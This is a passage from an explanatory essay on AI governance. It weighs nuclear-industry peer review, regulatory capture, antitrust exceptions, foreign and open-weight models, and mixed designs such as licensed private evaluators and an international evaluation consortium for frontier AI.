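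In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant in the early 1980s had about seven automatic shutdowns a year and produced 63 per cent of its maximum output. By 2010 a typical plant had none and produced 91 per cent. INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and every shutdown cost a plant money. Every operator joined INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members.

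At the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, INPO understood the problem before the regulator did, but the company listened only after the regulator ordered a shutdown. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and both the chief executive and the president left.

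The most important difference between the two programmes is that a badly run nuclear plant faced inspectors, higher premiums and possible closure, while a chemical company could break its promises quietly. Nuclear operators also had more reason to care about each other's mistakes, because another meltdown might have shut down the whole industry. And they mostly served separate regions, so a company could teach a neighbour to run its reactors better without losing customers.

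AI developers are partly in the same position, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete fiercely, and the Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of INPO's advisory board, acknowledges that few would want to lend out key employees or risk leaking trade secrets. He thinks enough engineers worry about AI safety to staff a peer review system if the pay is good. He is more concerned that the American government may no longer be able to make a credible threat of regulation. Without that threat, an AI standards body with inspectors like INPO's could still do as poorly as Responsible Care.

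### Capture and the "cartel" charge

Regulatory capture happens when a rule-maker comes to serve the companies it should be regulating. It happened to the predecessor of FINRA, the American self-regulator for brokers. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured it for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who had followed a pricing convention that cost investors money.

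Thomas would try to prevent capture through the body's board and funding. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. A levy on the companies that provide computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Every new board member, including the independent ones, would need the support of a majority of the industry members. Thomas wants this rule so that the industry respects the independent members, but it would also let the industry keep out anyone it expected to be too strict.

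Companies can also capture an agency. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. In August, Amodei responded to this kind of criticism by saying that people wrongly think they must choose between regulation that concentrates power and AI that is freely available to everyone (Fortune, 2026). He said that institutions such as courts can also spread power. That is true, but it doesn't show that the particular rules Anthropic wants would be fair to its competitors.

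The "cartel" charge from Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is more specific. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, and that "the dispute is over who writes them". Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome. But in November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose company signatories agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too. So Gomez seems to object to who is in charge rather than to testing itself.

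A fixed cost falls hardest on small companies. An audit costing $3 million a year would take 3 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one that earns $30 billion. Exempting models below a threshold helps only if the large companies don't control the threshold, so Thomas would let the government supervisor set it. He would also give start-ups that build frontier models a vote on the rules, and argues that taking part would cost them little compared with the computing power they already buy.

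Antitrust law provides some protection against abuse. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private American standards association with people recruited to vote against a competing plastic product, and won by four votes. One of the makers lost an antitrust case over it, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1988.

The same law could make a safety agreement risky. Competitors can usually agree on how to test a model, but an agreement to hold models back resembles the restrictions on supply that antitrust law exists to prevent. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which can shield voluntary agreements among companies from antitrust claims. Any exception would have to be narrow, because Gomez would be right if it also covered prices or the terms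 on which competitors could join.

### Would a private body crowd out the law?

A private standards body could give politicians an excuse to do nothing. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can be part of AI regulation but must not replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says in TechCentral that a process limited to the companies solves their problems while "giving governments cover to appear to be doing something".

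The White House accord of September could have this effect. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes a White House statement that the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If the signatories do this, opponents of the FRONTIER Act will be able to say that companies already have auditors, but if they don't, its supporters will have a good example of why a law is necessary.

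Defenders of voluntary standards reply that the standards give legislators something to copy, as the companies' safety policies did in California, New York and Illinois. They also point out that a private body cannot displace a law that has no chance of passing. This second argument is good while Congress is deadlocked, but weaker when a bill is close to passing and a few undecided members want a reason to vote against it. Public opinion makes it somewhat less likely that voluntary standards will displace a law, since 80 per cent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if this slows progress, according to Lawfare.

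Steele's objection applies most strongly to an industry body, because its members may prefer it to a law. A non-profit could also reassure politicians too much, but it would be freer to tell them that its standards weren't working.

### Companies and countries that stay outside

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited Karnofsky's old worry that less careful companies would overtake a careful one. An industry body reduces this problem if nearly all the leading developers join, because they would all face the same delays. But the least careful company has the most to gain from staying out. The best reason to prefer a government agency is that it can bind every company that sells in its country.

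Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Thomas proposes a law that would forbid cloud providers, resellers and other businesses from offering a foreign model in the United States until the American body had certified it. Foreign companies would have no vote on the rules, partly because their staff could not get security clearance for the most sensitive tests. For *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, the supervisor would keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. A business that used an open-weight model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

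Thomas accepts that a determined individual would still get an unapproved model, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That is probably true of ordinary harms, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, because a terrorist could download the model at home and would have no reason to register. As TechCentral notes, no authority can recall a model once its weights are public. None of the three designs solves this problem. Governments would have to persuade or force developers not to publish dangerous weights.

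That requires other countries to cooperate. Wheeler told TechCentral that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, worked because countries and firms faced real penalties if they did not comply. Amodei suggests a comparable penalty for AI, in which a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules would share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries outside it. Countries would join to get the chips, though China might instead work harder to make its own.

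Google proposes a less confrontational approach, in which each country would test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. Thomas considers this the lasting solution. Developers would not have to repeat the same tests in every country, but a country that wanted to help its own industry could approve models too easily, so each government would need some way to check the others' work.

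According to Stan, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in September. So far, the countries and companies that matter most have not joined such agreements. Six governments and ten companies backed the Paris call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. BetaKit also reports that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

### Mixed designs

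Amodei leaves open whether the government should test models itself. Instead of hiring all the testers, the government could authorise private organisations to evaluate models against set standards, and then inspect their work. He calls this a "regulatory markets" approach. It would combine private evaluators' expertise with an agency's legal power. Because the tests would be compulsory, it would also answer the objections that voluntary standards could displace the law and slow only careful developers. It would cover foreign models only as far as the law controlled their access to the market.

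Licensing evaluators would not prevent capture if developers could still choose among them. The trial in Gujarat suggests that a licence alone would not keep evaluators honest, so the government would also have to assign them or repeat some of their tests. In 2024 the advocacy group ARI proposed a related measure, an AI Auditing Oversight Board, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024). The board would have protected the integrity of outside audits, much as a non-profit created by Congress does for the audits of public companies.

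Another version would reward developers for joining. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* describes a network of private institutes, overseen by the federal government, whose certificates would protect developers from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. An institute could withdraw a certificate at any time. Many companies would probably join, but people harmed by a certified model could lose the right to compensation. A critic in The Dispatch adds that the scheme depends on the threat of unreasonable lawsuits. If legislators made liability law fairer to responsible developers, those developers would have much less reason to join.

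Thomas's proposed supervised industry body answers more of the objections than the unsupervised one the companies are reportedly planning. Congress would make membership compulsory and create the antitrust exception, and the supervisor would set the threshold and approve every rule. The body would carry out examinations and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the supervisor would impose large fines and suspend models already in use. Thomas wants to build this supervisor from part of CAISI. But his design needs more from Congress than Amodei's does, because Congress would have to create both a strong supervisor and a private body. It also gives up some of the speed that was supposed to justify a private body, because under American constitutional law such a body's rules cannot take effect until the government approves them.

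In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers and outside evaluators form a single international organisation to coordinate evaluations and produce standards from them. They listed only six outside evaluators of large-scale risks at the time, and worried that these duplicated some work, neglected other risks and faced bad incentives. The consortium would also help to manage responsible scaling policies and coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed a danger.

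They argue in part that a consortium would simplify communication. If five developers, six evaluators and four regulators each had to deal separately with every member of the other two groups, they would need 74 relationships, compared with 15 if they all went through a consortium. An evaluator that discovers a new way around a safeguard could then tell the consortium, which could warn every developer with a similar model.

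The consortium would reach further than a national agency and could include smaller developers from many countries, which partly answers Gomez. But it could not compel anyone, and having developers as members would expose it to capture. It may be most useful as a supplier of common tests and methods to the evaluators that different governments license. A laboratory in London and one in Washington could then check each other's results, but each government would still have to decide whether to block a model.
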